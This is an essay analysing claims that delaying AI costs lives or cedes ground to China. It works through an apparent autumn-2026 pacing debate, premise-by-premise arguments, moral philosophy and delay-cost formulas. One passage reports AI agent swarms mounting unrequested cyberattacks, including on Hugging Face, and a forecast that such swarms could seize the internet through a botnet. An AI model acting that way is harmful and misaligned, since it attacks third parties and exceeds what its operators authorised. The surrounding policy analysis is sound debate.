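# The cost-of-inaction argument for deploying AI: how to judge claims that delay costs lives or lets a rival get there first

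## What the cost-of-inaction argument says and who makes it

The cost-of-inaction argument is that deploying artificial intelligence (AI) later, or not at all, does harm that must count against caution. Deploying a system means putting it to use outside the laboratory, for example in a hospital, an army or a phone. People usually make the argument in reply to a proposal for a safety test before release, a licensing law, a slowdown or a ban. The argument is plainly right that such a proposal has a downside if the system would have done some good in the meantime, and that counting only the accidents it might prevent leaves this out. People disagree about how much good the system would have done and what else it might have done.

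Advocates of the humanitarian framing measure the harm of delay by the deaths, illness or poverty that AI would have prevented. They hold that AI will save people who now die, and that each month of delay adds to the number it reaches too late. The best-known version is in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* by the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023), who wrote that any deceleration of AI will cost lives and called deaths that AI could have prevented, had it not been blocked, "a form of murder".

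In the race framing, a rival state or company, usually China, will deploy first if we hold back, so our restraint would leave the technology in the world but in worse hands. Mike Johnson, Speaker of the US House of Representatives, gave a short version on 15 September 2026, when he told reporters that a moratorium on AI development was impossible "because then we will lose our edge to China" (Reuters, *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge*, 2026).

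The two arguments often appear in the same speech, but they rest on different facts, so a listener can accept either one and reject the other. Andreessen's claim depends on AI curing people, and it would hold even if only one country could build AI. Johnson's depends on a rival being able and willing to go ahead, whether or not AI ever cures anyone.

Neither quotation comes with much support. Andreessen lists car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire among the causes of death he says AI can fix, but he doesn't estimate how many deaths AI would prevent or say when. His wider case is economic. He cites the economist William Nordhaus's finding that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of the value it produces, so nearly all of the loss from a delay would fall on the public. A writer for Fortune (2023) replied the next day with two questions that still apply. Was anyone seriously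 asking to slow AI down in science and medicine? And what about the lives that AI might, just as theoretically, end?

### The terms of the debate

Both framings depend on a counterfactual, meaning what would happen if the decision went the other way. If a woman takes a cold remedy and feels well a week later, but would have felt well by then anyway, the remedy did nothing for her. Similarly, the charge of murder holds for a particular death only if the AI that somebody stopped would have been ready in time, worked, and reached that patient.

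A baseline is the course of events against which we measure a loss or gain. A forty-minute bus ride saves a commuter ten minutes if he used to walk for fifty, but adds ten if he used to drive for thirty. Much of the disagreement over delay is about which baseline to use. A slower programme results in more deaths than the fastest development anyone can imagine, but it may still save lives compared with today's death rates, only fewer of them or later.

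Opportunity cost is the value of the best alternative we give up. Someone who keeps her savings in a drawer loses the interest she could have earned, even though none of the cash goes missing. Advocates of deploying AI quickly think caution causes a similar loss, even when nothing visibly goes wrong.

Expected value is the average result of a choice, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. A raffle ticket with a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning £200 has an expected value of £2, so it is a poor buy at £3. Similarly, a yearly one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a £300,000 house is an expected loss of £300 a year, which is why people buy insurance against fires they will probably never have. Expected value can be used to compare a likely, moderate harm from waiting with an unlikely, enormous harm from going ahead. But the calculation requires probabilities, which are mostly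 what people disagree about.

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given time. A model can lose this label when more capable ones come out, even though it hasn't become any worse. A program that only reads X-rays is not a frontier model, however useful it is.

The terms "pause" and "pacing" are easy to confuse. A pause, which Johnson calls a moratorium, stops a defined activity, such as training or releasing frontier models, for a time or until a condition is met. Pacing means deliberately running frontier AI development below its maximum speed while existing systems stay in use.

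### The pacing debate of autumn 2026

Three days before Johnson spoke, on 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, a leading AI company that develops the Claude models, published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He wrote that the industry must slow the rate at which it improves its models' capabilities. First, he argued that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI programs that carry out long tasks by themselves) had mounted cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds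 of billions of dollars of damage. That figure is one executive's forecast, but he offered it in support of a slowdown that would lose his company sales.

Amodei proposed three steps. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators employee-level access to check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei said explicitly that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress.

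Rivals backed him quickly. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed on the need to pace the frontier and promised evaluators of his own, while Elon Musk of xAI posted "Dario is right". Outlook India noted in *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto's newsletter essay *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

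The White House said no, and President Donald Trump's answer, as Alberto relates it, was that whoever wins AI wins. On 13 September Johnson took a similar line on CNN, saying that China "will overlap" the United States if the government begins to regulate AI development (Murphy, 2026, *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*). His remarks two days later were milder than the headline suggested. Reuters also quotes him as saying that companies which want to slow down should do so, and that the country needs independent auditors and transparency from developers. Amodei had not asked for a moratorium, and the first step he proposed was a form of independent audit. Johnson and Amodei disagreed mainly about whether government should help set the pace.

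Beijing rejected the framing. Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, quoted Chinese experts who said both American positions aimed to contain China. One of them, the telecom analyst Ma Jihua, also described a race. He predicted that no company would actually slow down, since each wants the others to slow down while it keeps going. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper sound global governance of AI. The two sides also disagree about how far China trails. Alberto thinks it is too far behind for pacing to endanger the Western lead, while the experts Qi quotes say fast-improving Chinese models are making American firms nervous.

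Essayists joined in over the next two weeks. A Financial Times columnist, in *‘I told you so’ will be too late*, reprinted in The Irish Times, supported slowing down because the risks are unknown, perhaps huge, and hard to contain. The columnist also noted a proposal by two former US Treasury secretaries, Hank Paulson and Robert Rubin, for an AI cooperation treaty between Washington and Beijing, but guessed that little would happen because the companies could not restrain themselves and governments would plead national security. Venkatesh Rao (2026), in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing*, also supported slowing down, but because he wants AI to advance fast and thinks a smooth, slower advance gets there sooner. On 28 September, Ravi Kumar S (2026) argued against slowing down in a TIME essay, *The Case Against Pacing the AI Frontier*, titled in response to Amodei's.

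By late autumn the White House had shifted somewhat on oversight, but not on speed. It set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, credited the accord with advocating steps similar to his embedded evaluators. In the November elections the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice. The poll combined two issues, and a voter could object to a nearby data centre without having an opinion on frontier models.

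Amodei published his second essay on 30 November, with an outline for legislation. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (Common Dreams, 2026) lists among the proposals giving the government power to block models that fail independent safety tests, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. Anthropic had also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks. Some critics thought this was far too little. Representative Greg Casar answered that Congress must ban AI too powerful for humans to control, and pointed to a bill that he and Senator Bernie Sanders had written.

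Trump also used the race argument to promote ordinary legislation. On 3 December he signed a law that speeds up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects, and he presented it as a way to help the United States compete with China, as Neenan (2026) reported in *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*. His administration had said that the law would allow more data centres. The inaction that supposedly helps China in this case is slow environmental review, which has little to do with whether anyone should pause a frontier model.

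### Who makes the argument

The speakers in this debate defend different claims, and evidence for one claim may do nothing for another.

Andreessen, an investor, makes the broadest version of the argument. He objects to slowing AI in any use, which rules out even a delay that saves more people than it loses. Officials such as Johnson make a claim about their country's position. Johnson spoke of national security and "every American family", so a cancer statistic would neither support nor weaken his argument. Qi reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI labs should answer for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China.

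Company heads have their own version of the race framing, in which the rival is another company. Amodei describes Anthropic's founding idea as a bet that a careful developer near the front can move the rest of the industry towards better safety practices, and so leave the world at less risk than if the company did not exist. He admits that being ahead also accelerates the field.

Philosophers tend to defend conditional claims. In a paper on when to launch superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), for instance, Nick Bostrom weighs the deaths during a delay against the chance that a hasty launch kills everyone. Such claims depend on the probabilities assumed, so anyone who quotes the conclusion should include them.

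Doctors and patients usually want something smaller, such as permission to use a particular program on particular scans or earlier access to a particular drug. They may also have the best evidence, because researchers can test one tool on one disease and count the results. Success in those tests is a reason to approve that tool quickly, but it does not show that anyone should train the next frontier model faster. A politician who tells a patient's story in support of a data centre is arguing for something different.

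Amodei is hard to classify as a friend or an enemy of AI, and he accepts much of both the argument that delay costs lives and the argument that it helps rivals. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself survived a cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. He believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years, and that declining to build it would deprive humanity of those benefits or simply hand AI to authoritarian powers. The Indian Express reports in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* that he also says any slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and that he wants tighter controls on advanced chips to prevent this.

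Amodei can hold all this and still ask for a slower pace because he treats frontier models and their uses as separate problems. In an earlier essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he wrote that in fields such as medicine he worries more about regulators slowing progress than about their missing important risks. For the frontier models themselves, he wanted mandatory tests and a government power to block release, modeled on aircraft certification. This partly answers the question Fortune's writer asked in 2023, since even a leading advocate of slowing frontier AI wants medicine to go faster. Some future cures may depend on models that nobody has trained yet, though, and slowing the frontier would delay those cures. Amodei accepts such delays from a slowdown but not from a stop. In November he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", and he added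 that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

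## Writing the argument out premise by premise

"Delay costs lives" and "China will get there first" are both conclusions. Speakers seldom state the premises each one depends on, which are the claims a listener can check. Once someone writes the premises out, critics have to say which one they reject, and supporters have to give evidence for each.

### The humanitarian argument

The humanitarian argument needs four premises:

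1. The AI in question would prevent a certain harm, such as deaths from a disease.
2. The proposed delay would postpone that benefit by a certain time.
3. Nothing else would prevent the same harm in the meantime.
4. Deploying the AI would do no comparable harm of its own.

Therefore, the delay is wrong.

In an invented case, a hospital wants a program that spots lung tumours on scans and would save ten patients a year whose tumours the doctors miss. A six-month safety review would lead to five deaths if the hospital had no other way to catch those tumours and the review found no dangerous faults. If the hospital already had an older program that would save six of those ten patients, the review would lead to only two deaths. If the reviewers also found and fixed a fault that would have killed three patients, the delay would save one life overall.

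The premise that a six-month review makes patients wait six months longer is easy to overlook, and it isn't always true. If the hospital needs a year to install new scanners anyway, and the review can run during that year, the review adds no delay.

In debates about frontier models, people disagree most about whether deployment would do comparable harm. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) argues for speed because he expects AI to benefit billions of people alive today, mainly through faster medical progress and greater prosperity. A critic can accept those benefits and still reject the conclusion if she thinks a rushed frontier model might kill many of the same people.

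### The race argument

The race argument also needs four premises, and none of them mentions medicine:

1. A rival will deploy at about the same time, whatever we do.
2. Its deployment would be worse than ours.
3. Our speed affects which of us is first.
4. Our restraint would not change how the rival behaves.

Therefore, we should not hold back.

Johnson's remark that a moratorium would lose America its edge to China states only the premise about speed. In a fuller version printed in Time, some people worry that if a safer laboratory pauses, a more reckless one, for example in China, may end up shaping the future. This version adds a reason to care who wins. Without it, the argument would give the reckless laboratory an equally good reason to hurry.

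Whether a delay changes who gets there first depends on the size of the gap between us and the rival. If we are eight months ahead, a three-month delay still leaves us five months ahead, while a one-year delay puts us four months behind. Anyone who says that any delay lets the rival win is therefore claiming that the two are almost level, and should be able to explain how they know.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) points out that someone who fears that others will build a dangerous machine can try to build a safer one sooner or try to stop people building such machines at all. The race argument's premise about restraint rules out the second option, and with it negotiation, by assuming that the rival will go ahead regardless. Acting on that assumption may make it true. Mateusz, who wrote about AI arms races for the research group Convergence Analysis, warns that an American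 crash programme could provoke the Chinese programme it was meant to answer.

Mateusz also complains that advocates of racing usually defend only their final recommendation and leave in the background the claims that AI could give one country a decisive strategic advantage and that the United States could build such AI soon enough. The argument is also missing a premise about what the winner does next. *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races* raises the question of what good it does to beat a rival by a year and then stand by while it catches up. If the danger is that a reckless state will have powerful AI at all, getting there first helps only if the winner uses its lead to reduce that danger.

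### Four questions to ask of any claim

Most speeches don't contain enough detail to fill in these premises. Four questions usually bring out what is missing.

- *What would the proposal delay?* It might be research, the release of a frontier model, or a single application such as a scan reader.
- *Who would be delaying it?* A company that slows down alone leaves its competitors free to continue. A treaty might stop everyone.
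- *For how long?* "Slowing down AI" could mean six weeks or thirty years.
- *Compared with what?* The alternative might be the company's own earlier schedule, the fastest development imaginable, or a world with no new AI.

Suppose someone says that people died because Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. One company delayed one model relative to its own earlier plan, and took no existing model away from anyone. To show that the delay caused a death, the critic would need to identify a treatment that depended on the new model, that no other model could have helped to find in time, and that reached patients later because of the delay. Such a treatment may exist, but the critic would have to argue that it does, and can't rely on the general claim that AI saves lives.

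### A worked example: medical tools and frontier training

On 26 September 2026, two weeks after Amodei's first essay, Townhall (2026), a conservative American website, published a column against the slowdown he had called for. The columnist begins with a good point, which is that people use the word "AI" for very different things, and quotes an emergency doctor who says we apply it to a program that flags a spot on a lung, a tool that drafts notes during a consultation, a system that warns of sepsis, and the frontier models that now raise fears of cyberattacks and engineered germs. A rule written for frontier models could do real damage if officials applied it to the other tools.

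The column then gives many examples of useful medical AI. According to the columnist, the US Food and Drug Administration had authorised 1,614 medical devices that use AI by June 2026. One newly authorised program, Queen of Hearts, reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity) and detects heart attacks that the usual criteria miss. The columnist also cites an estimate that wider use of AI could save American healthcare $200–360 billion a year. The column ends with the advice "Don't slow down AI."

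That last sentence groups frontier models with existing medical AI, though the columnist had earlier distinguished them. Amodei was writing only about frontier models. Under his proposal, hospitals would keep using Queen of Hearts, and wider use of existing tools could continue to save money. The columnist is probably right that holding back all medical AI could harm patients, but names nobody who proposes doing so.

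The column's figures on medical harm have a similar gap. The columnist reports that a quarter of hospitalised Medicare patients (mostly Americans over 65) suffered harm in a single month, and that reviewers judged 43% of the harm preventable. Better staffing or cleaner equipment might have prevented some of it. The column does not estimate how much of the harm AI would have prevented, or how much only a future frontier model could prevent.

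Two of the columnist's points do connect medicine to the frontier. The first is an OpenAI case study of a general-purpose frontier model already used in antibiotic discovery. If today's model helps, a better one may help more. This supports the case against a slowdown, but the columnist doesn't say which drugs a slowdown would delay or for how long. The second is that alarm about frontier AI could scare patients, hospitals and investors away from harmless tools, even if laws on frontier AI didn't cover medical devices. The column's only evidence about attitudes points the other way, since 76% of doctors in a March survey saw advantages in AI for patient care, up from 65% a few years earlier. But the survey came six months before Amodei's essay, so it can't measure the essay's effect.

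The column would be fairly convincing if its conclusion were narrower. It supports not applying rules for frontier models to scan readers and heart monitors, and many people who want to slow frontier development could agree with that.

### When the two arguments work against each other

Speakers often combine the claim that delay costs lives with the claim that a rival will get there first. In one respect each claim weakens the other, because of replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same thing if we did not. The EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, has an example from the careers group 80,000 Hours. A surgeon performs a hundred life-saving operations, but if she had not taken the job, another surgeon probably would have, and most of those patients would have lived anyway.

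The same applies to countries. If China will deploy equally capable AI whatever America does, many of the cures will arrive anyway, and an American delay would cause fewer deaths than if America were the only source.

Suppose our system would save 1,000 lives a month and we delay it by twelve months. With no rival, the delay costs 12,000 lives. If a rival releases an equally good system two months after our original date, and everyone can use it, the delay costs only 2,000. If the rival's system reaches half of the patients, we lose 2,000 lives in the first two months and 500 in each of the other ten, or 7,000 altogether. In general, for a rival who arrives before our delay ends,

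lives lost = b × [g + (d − g) × (1 − s)]

where b is the number of lives our system would save each month, d is the length of our delay in months, g is the number of months before the rival deploys, and s is the share of our benefit that the rival's system supplies.

A speaker who predicts thousands of deaths from delay is assuming that s is small or g is large. If he adds that China is about to deploy the same thing, he is saying that g is small, so he needs a reason to think s is small.

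More people could die if a rival gets there first, for several reasons. The rival might keep its medicines for its own citizens or its allies. Its government might care about weapons and neglect disease, in which case the race is real but the cures don't come. Our own regulators might refuse to let hospitals use a foreign system. Or the rival's system might do extra harm. If it killed 300 people a month who would have lived had we gone first, ten months would add 3,000 deaths to the 7,000 above.

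History gives some reason to expect that benefits spread. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which every developed country now has, regardless of who had it first. But electricity took decades to spread, and people who are ill now may not live that long.

Replaceability is also rarely complete. *Replaceability arguments are overblown* points out that some firms hire every good candidate they can find, so a candidate who declines a job there is not replaced by someone else. Drug research may be similar, since two laboratories with equally good AI could find different drugs. The second laboratory's work would then not make up for the first one's delay.

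Which argument is stronger therefore depends on who would be delaying. If one country slows down alone, the race argument is at its strongest, but fewer lives are lost because other countries continue the work. A worldwide slowdown would keep any country from overtaking another, but more lives would be lost with each month of delay because no country would be continuing the work. The objection that China would win therefore applies only when one country slows down alone, unless it means that China would cheat on a worldwide agreement.

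### From "could have been saved" to "killed"

Even if a delay costs lives, saying that whoever caused it killed people is a further step, and calling it murder, as Andreessen did, goes further still. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether doing harm is worse than allowing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm* (Woollard, Howard-Snyder and Unruh, 2025) describes the best-known test case, which James Rachels invented. Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to drown his cousin, finds the boy already unconscious under the water, and does nothing. Most people think Jones is about as bad as Smith, and Rachels concluded that killing is in itself no worse than letting die.

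Rachels admitted that this was "a radical idea". The Encyclopedia of Ethics entry *Killing and letting die* (2001) describes the common view that we don't consider ourselves murderers when we fail to give to famine relief, even if we feel somewhat guilty. Anyone who uses Rachels to condemn a cautious legislator must also condemn everybody who could have given more to famine relief, probably including themselves. Jones also wants the boy dead and knows that lifting him out would save him, whereas the legislator wants to prevent accidents and doesn't know whether the AI would have worked. The philosopher Warren Quinn holds that blame depends heavily on motive and expected harm, so on his view the legislator would deserve much less blame than Jones even if both had let someone die.

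But a government that bans a company from selling a working medical program stops someone else from helping, which is not quite the same as standing by. Hanser (1999), in *Killing, Letting Die and Preventing People From Being Saved*, treats preventing rescue as a separate category. He considers it a way of doing harm, but thinks it is morally on a par with letting die.

Two cases from the philosopher Jeff McMahan show why it matters whose help is withdrawn. In one, a man leaps from a burning building, a firefighter puts a net below him, and the man's enemy pulls it away. In the other, an accountant is about to give a tenth of a client's income to save people in a poor village, and the client finds out and phones to cancel the gift. Most people would say that the enemy kills, while the client only lets people die, because the help he withdraws is his own and has not yet reached anyone.

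A company that slows its own training is like the donor. A government that takes another firm's proven tool away from patients looks more like the enemy with the net, though its motive is different. But if it acts to protect other people, it may be closer to a firefighter who moves the net to catch five people instead of one, which McMahan counts as letting the one die. A model that nobody has trained is harder to fit into these cases, because there is no net to move yet. So the word "killed" is least of a stretch when officials block a tool that already works, and most of a stretch when a company postpones its own next model.

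A patient has a right not to be poisoned, and may have a right to a treatment that his insurer has promised, but it's hard to see whom he could claim an undiscovered cure from. A scientist who retires a year before she would have found it has wronged nobody. This defends a company that slows itself down, but it is a weaker defense of a government that forces companies to slow down, because the patient can admit that nobody owed him the invention and still object that the state stopped a willing inventor from making it.

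The race framing raises a similar problem about actions that make no difference. Pomona College's lecture notes *Making No Difference* (2019) discuss the common thought that it would be better if nobody did a certain thing, but that my doing it would make things no worse, since someone else would do it anyway. Howard-Snyder's example is an SS officer, Franz, who tortures a man to death when his colleague Hans would otherwise have done the same. Hans's readiness doesn't excuse Franz. An advocate of racing has a better defence than Franz because he claims his own side's AI will do less harm than the rival's. If he can't support that premise, he can only claim that someone would have done it anyway.

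### How the baseline decides who seems to do harm

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between treatment plans for a disease expected to kill 600. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving everyone, 72% preferred the certain option. The researchers then described the same certain option to another group as one in which 400 people would die, and only 22% chose it. The outcomes were identical, but the second description presented them as losses rather than gains.

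Descriptions of an AI delay can work the same way. Suppose fast deployment would prevent 10,000 deaths and careful deployment would prevent 9,000. A critic can say that caution kills 1,000 people, and a supporter can say that careful AI saves 9,000. Both have the numbers right, but the critic is comparing careful deployment with fast deployment, and the supporter is comparing it with no deployment.

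In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) objects to writers who compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, because that implies waiting is safe. He prefers to compare it to risky surgery for someone who will otherwise die of heart disease, since 170,000 people already die every day. He is right that waiting is dangerous too. But the surgery comparison assumes that the operation can cure the patient, and the daily deaths count against waiting only to the extent that superintelligence would prevent them.

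The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks the correct baseline for deciding who does harm is what would happen if the agent did not intervene. That baseline depends on whose conduct we are judging. If the regulator does nothing, the company deploys and some patients live, so a ban seems to take something from them. If the company does nothing, those patients die of their diseases but no bystander dies in an AI accident, so the company seems to impose a risk by deploying. Kamm also makes an exception for cases in which something else would have caused the same harm anyway, which is the situation the race argument describes.

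Consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think most of this misses the point. In their view, doing harm is no worse than allowing it, and a woman who would have survived with a new treatment has lost just as much whether we say the regulator killed her, let her die or kept others from saving her. This seems to me the best reply available to the humanitarian side, and it gives even a legislator who finds the charge of murder absurd a reason to care about the woman. But it also applies to people who die because a company deployed too soon. If a delay would lead to 1,000 deaths and a hasty release would lead to 2,000, a consequentialist should choose the delay.

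## Estimating how many lives a delay costs

Estimates of how many people would die because of a delay often start from the 170,000 daily deaths that Bostrom cites, or about 62 million a year. That is a fair count of the world's deaths, but it is misleading to multiply it by the length of a proposed delay and attribute all the resulting deaths to the delay, as in the claim that a six-month pause would kill 31 million people.

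A delay could cost as many lives as the daily death toll implies only if the AI would otherwise have prevented every death on Earth from its first day, including deaths from murder, drowning and old age. Even a perfect cure for cancer would fall far short of that. Cancer kills almost 10 million people a year, as Tristan Harris notes in Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*. If every cancer patient were cured tomorrow, more than 50 million people a year would still die of something else. Harris is criticising what accelerationists call the invisible graveyard, meaning all the people whom faster progress might have saved. Such a graveyard may well exist, but the daily death toll gives only an upper limit on its size.

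### A formula for the cost of delay

A better estimate multiplies three numbers:

lives lost = D × p × t

where D is the number of deaths a year, p is the share of them that the delayed AI could prevent once it is fully in use, and t is the extra time, in years, that patients wait because of the delay.

Suppose the AI would eventually prevent one death in ten, and a one-year delay makes patients wait 0.3 years longer for it. The delay would then lead to about 1.9 million deaths (62 million × 10% × 0.3). That is an enormous loss, but only 3% of the headline figure.

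These inputs are illustrative, and no study supports 10% or 0.3 in particular. The table varies them by a factor of ten to show how much the estimate depends on them.

| Case, for a one-year delay | D | p | t | Lives lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 62 million | 10% | 0.3 | 1.9 million |
| The AI helps with only one group of diseases | 6.2 million | 10% | 0.3 | 190,000 |
| The AI prevents few deaths | 62 million | 1% | 0.3 | 190,000 |
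| The delay hardly reaches patients | 62 million | 10% | 0.03 | 190,000 |
| The AI prevents few deaths and the delay hardly reaches patients | 62 million | 1% | 0.03 | 19,000 |
| The AI prevents every death | 62 million | 100% | 0.3 | 19 million |

The highest estimate is a thousand times the lowest, so we learn very little from a single number given without its inputs.

An advocate can get close to the headline figure only by making strong assumptions. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could reduce everyone's yearly risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old. Fewer than six million of the world's eight billion people would then die each year, so p would be about 90%. If patients also waited the full extra year, the delay would lead to about 56 million deaths. Someone who quotes 170,000 deaths a day is therefore assuming an AI that nearly abolishes ageing, and can't use the same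 number to defend a program that reads scans.

### Why a year's delay costs a year of the plateau

On a graph of the lives a new technology saves each year, the line is flat at first, climbs as hospitals adopt the technology, and levels off when everyone who can benefit is getting it. A one-year delay shifts the whole line one year to the right. The lives lost are the area between the original line and the delayed one.

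In this invented example, the plateau is six million lives a year, and the figures are in millions.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Year 6 | Total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On time | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | |
| One year late | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| One year late, then catching up | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

If the whole schedule moves back a year, the losses are one, two, two and one million lives. They add up to six million, exactly the number saved in one year at the plateau, and this total is the same however quickly the line climbs. The loss from a delay therefore depends on how many lives AI would eventually save, though some critics of the humanitarian argument might say the loss is small because AI saves few lives today. The deaths may come a decade after the decision that caused them.

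The loss is much smaller if the delayed path catches up. In the last row, patients still start a year late, but by the fourth year they are no worse off, and the delay leads to the loss of two million lives instead of six million. In the formula, t falls from one year to a third of a year. Catching up is plausible if laboratories, factories and trial centres keep expanding during the delay, so that they can use the AI faster when it arrives. It is less plausible if the main thing missing is the AI itself. A delay could even set patients back by longer than it lasts, for example if investors lose interest and a research team breaks up.

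### A century of biology in ten years

The best-known case for a large p is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields, can direct experiments, and runs as millions of copies. He guesses that within five to ten years of its arrival, it would produce the biological progress that human scientists would have made in 50 to 100 years. He thinks this could let us reliably prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious disease, cut cancer deaths by 95% or more, and double the human lifespan. He also says that he used no rigorous method to make this list and that it will almost certainly be wrong in its details.

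Amodei argues that a very small number of discoveries, perhaps one a year, drive more than half of the progress in biology. Examples are the gene-editing technique CRISPR and mRNA vaccines. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than luck, and many could have come sooner. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to see that they could use it to edit genes. He concludes that with far more talent, such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast. This is a decent argument, but it benefits from hindsight, because we remember the neglected idea that led to CRISPR gene editing and forget the ones that were rightly neglected.

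His figures for cancer make it possible to separate what AI would add from what would happen anyway. He says that cancer death rates have been falling by about 2% a year. If that continued for ten years, and the population stayed the same, cancer would kill about 1.8 million fewer people a year than it does now, without any powerful AI. If AI squeezed a century of such progress into those ten years, cancer would kill about 8.7 million fewer. AI's own contribution would be the difference, 6.9 million lives a year. (A century at 2% a year reduces deaths by 87%. A 95% reduction would take nearly 150 years at that rate, so Amodei must expect AI to do somewhat better than compress the century.)

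The journalist Kelsey Piper is much less hopeful. According to Slow Boring's *Can AI Cure Cancer?*, she expects us to go on curing cancer at roughly the rate of the last 40 years, because language models are good at tasks whose answers people can check, which many tasks in cancer biology don't have. If she is right, AI would add little or nothing to the existing trend, and few cancer patients would die because of a delay.

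### Where new medicines wait

Amodei doubts that even powerful AI could fit a century of progress into one year, because progress depends on more than intelligence. Cells take days to grow and animal experiments take months, however clever the researcher. Good data are scarce, and the body is so complex that it's hard to change one part of it predictably.

He is more optimistic about clinical trials, which test treatments on people. He thinks they are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months because the vaccines worked so well. He expects very effective drugs designed by AI could get through trials in about a year.

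Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials*, objects that this confuses a trial's chance of success with its speed. Her example is osteoporosis, which weakens bones. Drug tests in one type of rat predict human results unusually well, and 83.7% of final-stage osteoporosis trials succeed, compared with about 57.8% across all diseases. But only two osteoporosis drugs remain in late-stage development. To show that a drug prevents fractures, researchers must wait for enough people to break bones, so a final-stage trial typically follows 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years and costs $500 million to $1 billion.

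Amodei has a partial answer, because a stronger effect is easier to detect. If a drug works twice as well, a trial needs only about a quarter as many patients. But the researchers still have to wait for patients to have fractures, and a drug against ageing might need decades to show that it lengthens lives. Teslo also points out that AI needs data from human trials to design better drugs, so slow trials hold back the AI as well.

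Money is another obstacle. Investors prefer diseases where trials finish quickly, and Teslo cites a finding that blood cancers attract 112% more private research money than solid tumours, partly because regulators more often accept early signs of benefit in blood cancers. In *F Cancer*, Marcus discusses an essay by the physician Emilia Javorsky, who says new antibiotics are unprofitable because doctors must use them sparingly. She also describes a cancer drug, tanespimycin, in which further investment was hard to justify because it was difficult to manufacture and its patent had little time left. Marcus agrees with her about incentives but thinks she underestimates the benefits of better AI.

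Even proven treatments may not reach patients. Joanna Grossman, a children's cancer doctor, says in an interview with the newsletter AI6P (*AISW #111*) that only about half of evidence-based medical practices ever enter routine care, after an average of 17 years. Amodei says that medicines generally do get used once they are developed. Both could be right, since prescribing a new pill is much easier than reorganising a ward. But a new drug would not prevent the many deaths that happen because a health system is poor or badly run.

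These obstacles affect the formula in different ways. A lack of funding or delivery reduces p, because medicines that never reach patients save nobody. A fixed waiting time does not reduce the loss. If every drug needs seven years of trials, a drug discovered a year later reaches patients a year later, and the same number of people miss it. But if trial centres already have more promising drugs than they can test, slowing the supply of new ones may not harm patients until the queue clears, so t is small. To show that delay is harmless, a critic therefore needs to show that the trials would be full, not just that they take years.

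### AI-designed drugs in trials

So far the evidence on AI and medicine comes from a few drugs. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) reports that by October 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug discovered or designed by AI. It also summarises the FDA's description of the three phases of trials:

| Phase | People | Usual length | Drugs that move on |
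|---|---|---|---|
| 1: safety and dose | 20–100 | Several months | About 70% |
| 2: signs of benefit, side effects | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| 3: benefit and safety at scale | 300–3,000 | 1–4 years | About 25–30% |

Multiplying these pass rates suggests that only 6% or 7% of drugs get through all three phases. Teslo puts the share at about 10%, and her figure for the last phase is roughly twice the FDA's, so the rates are uncertain. Either way, most drugs that enter trials fail. Among early AI-designed drugs, one got no further than phase 1 and another failed in phase 2.

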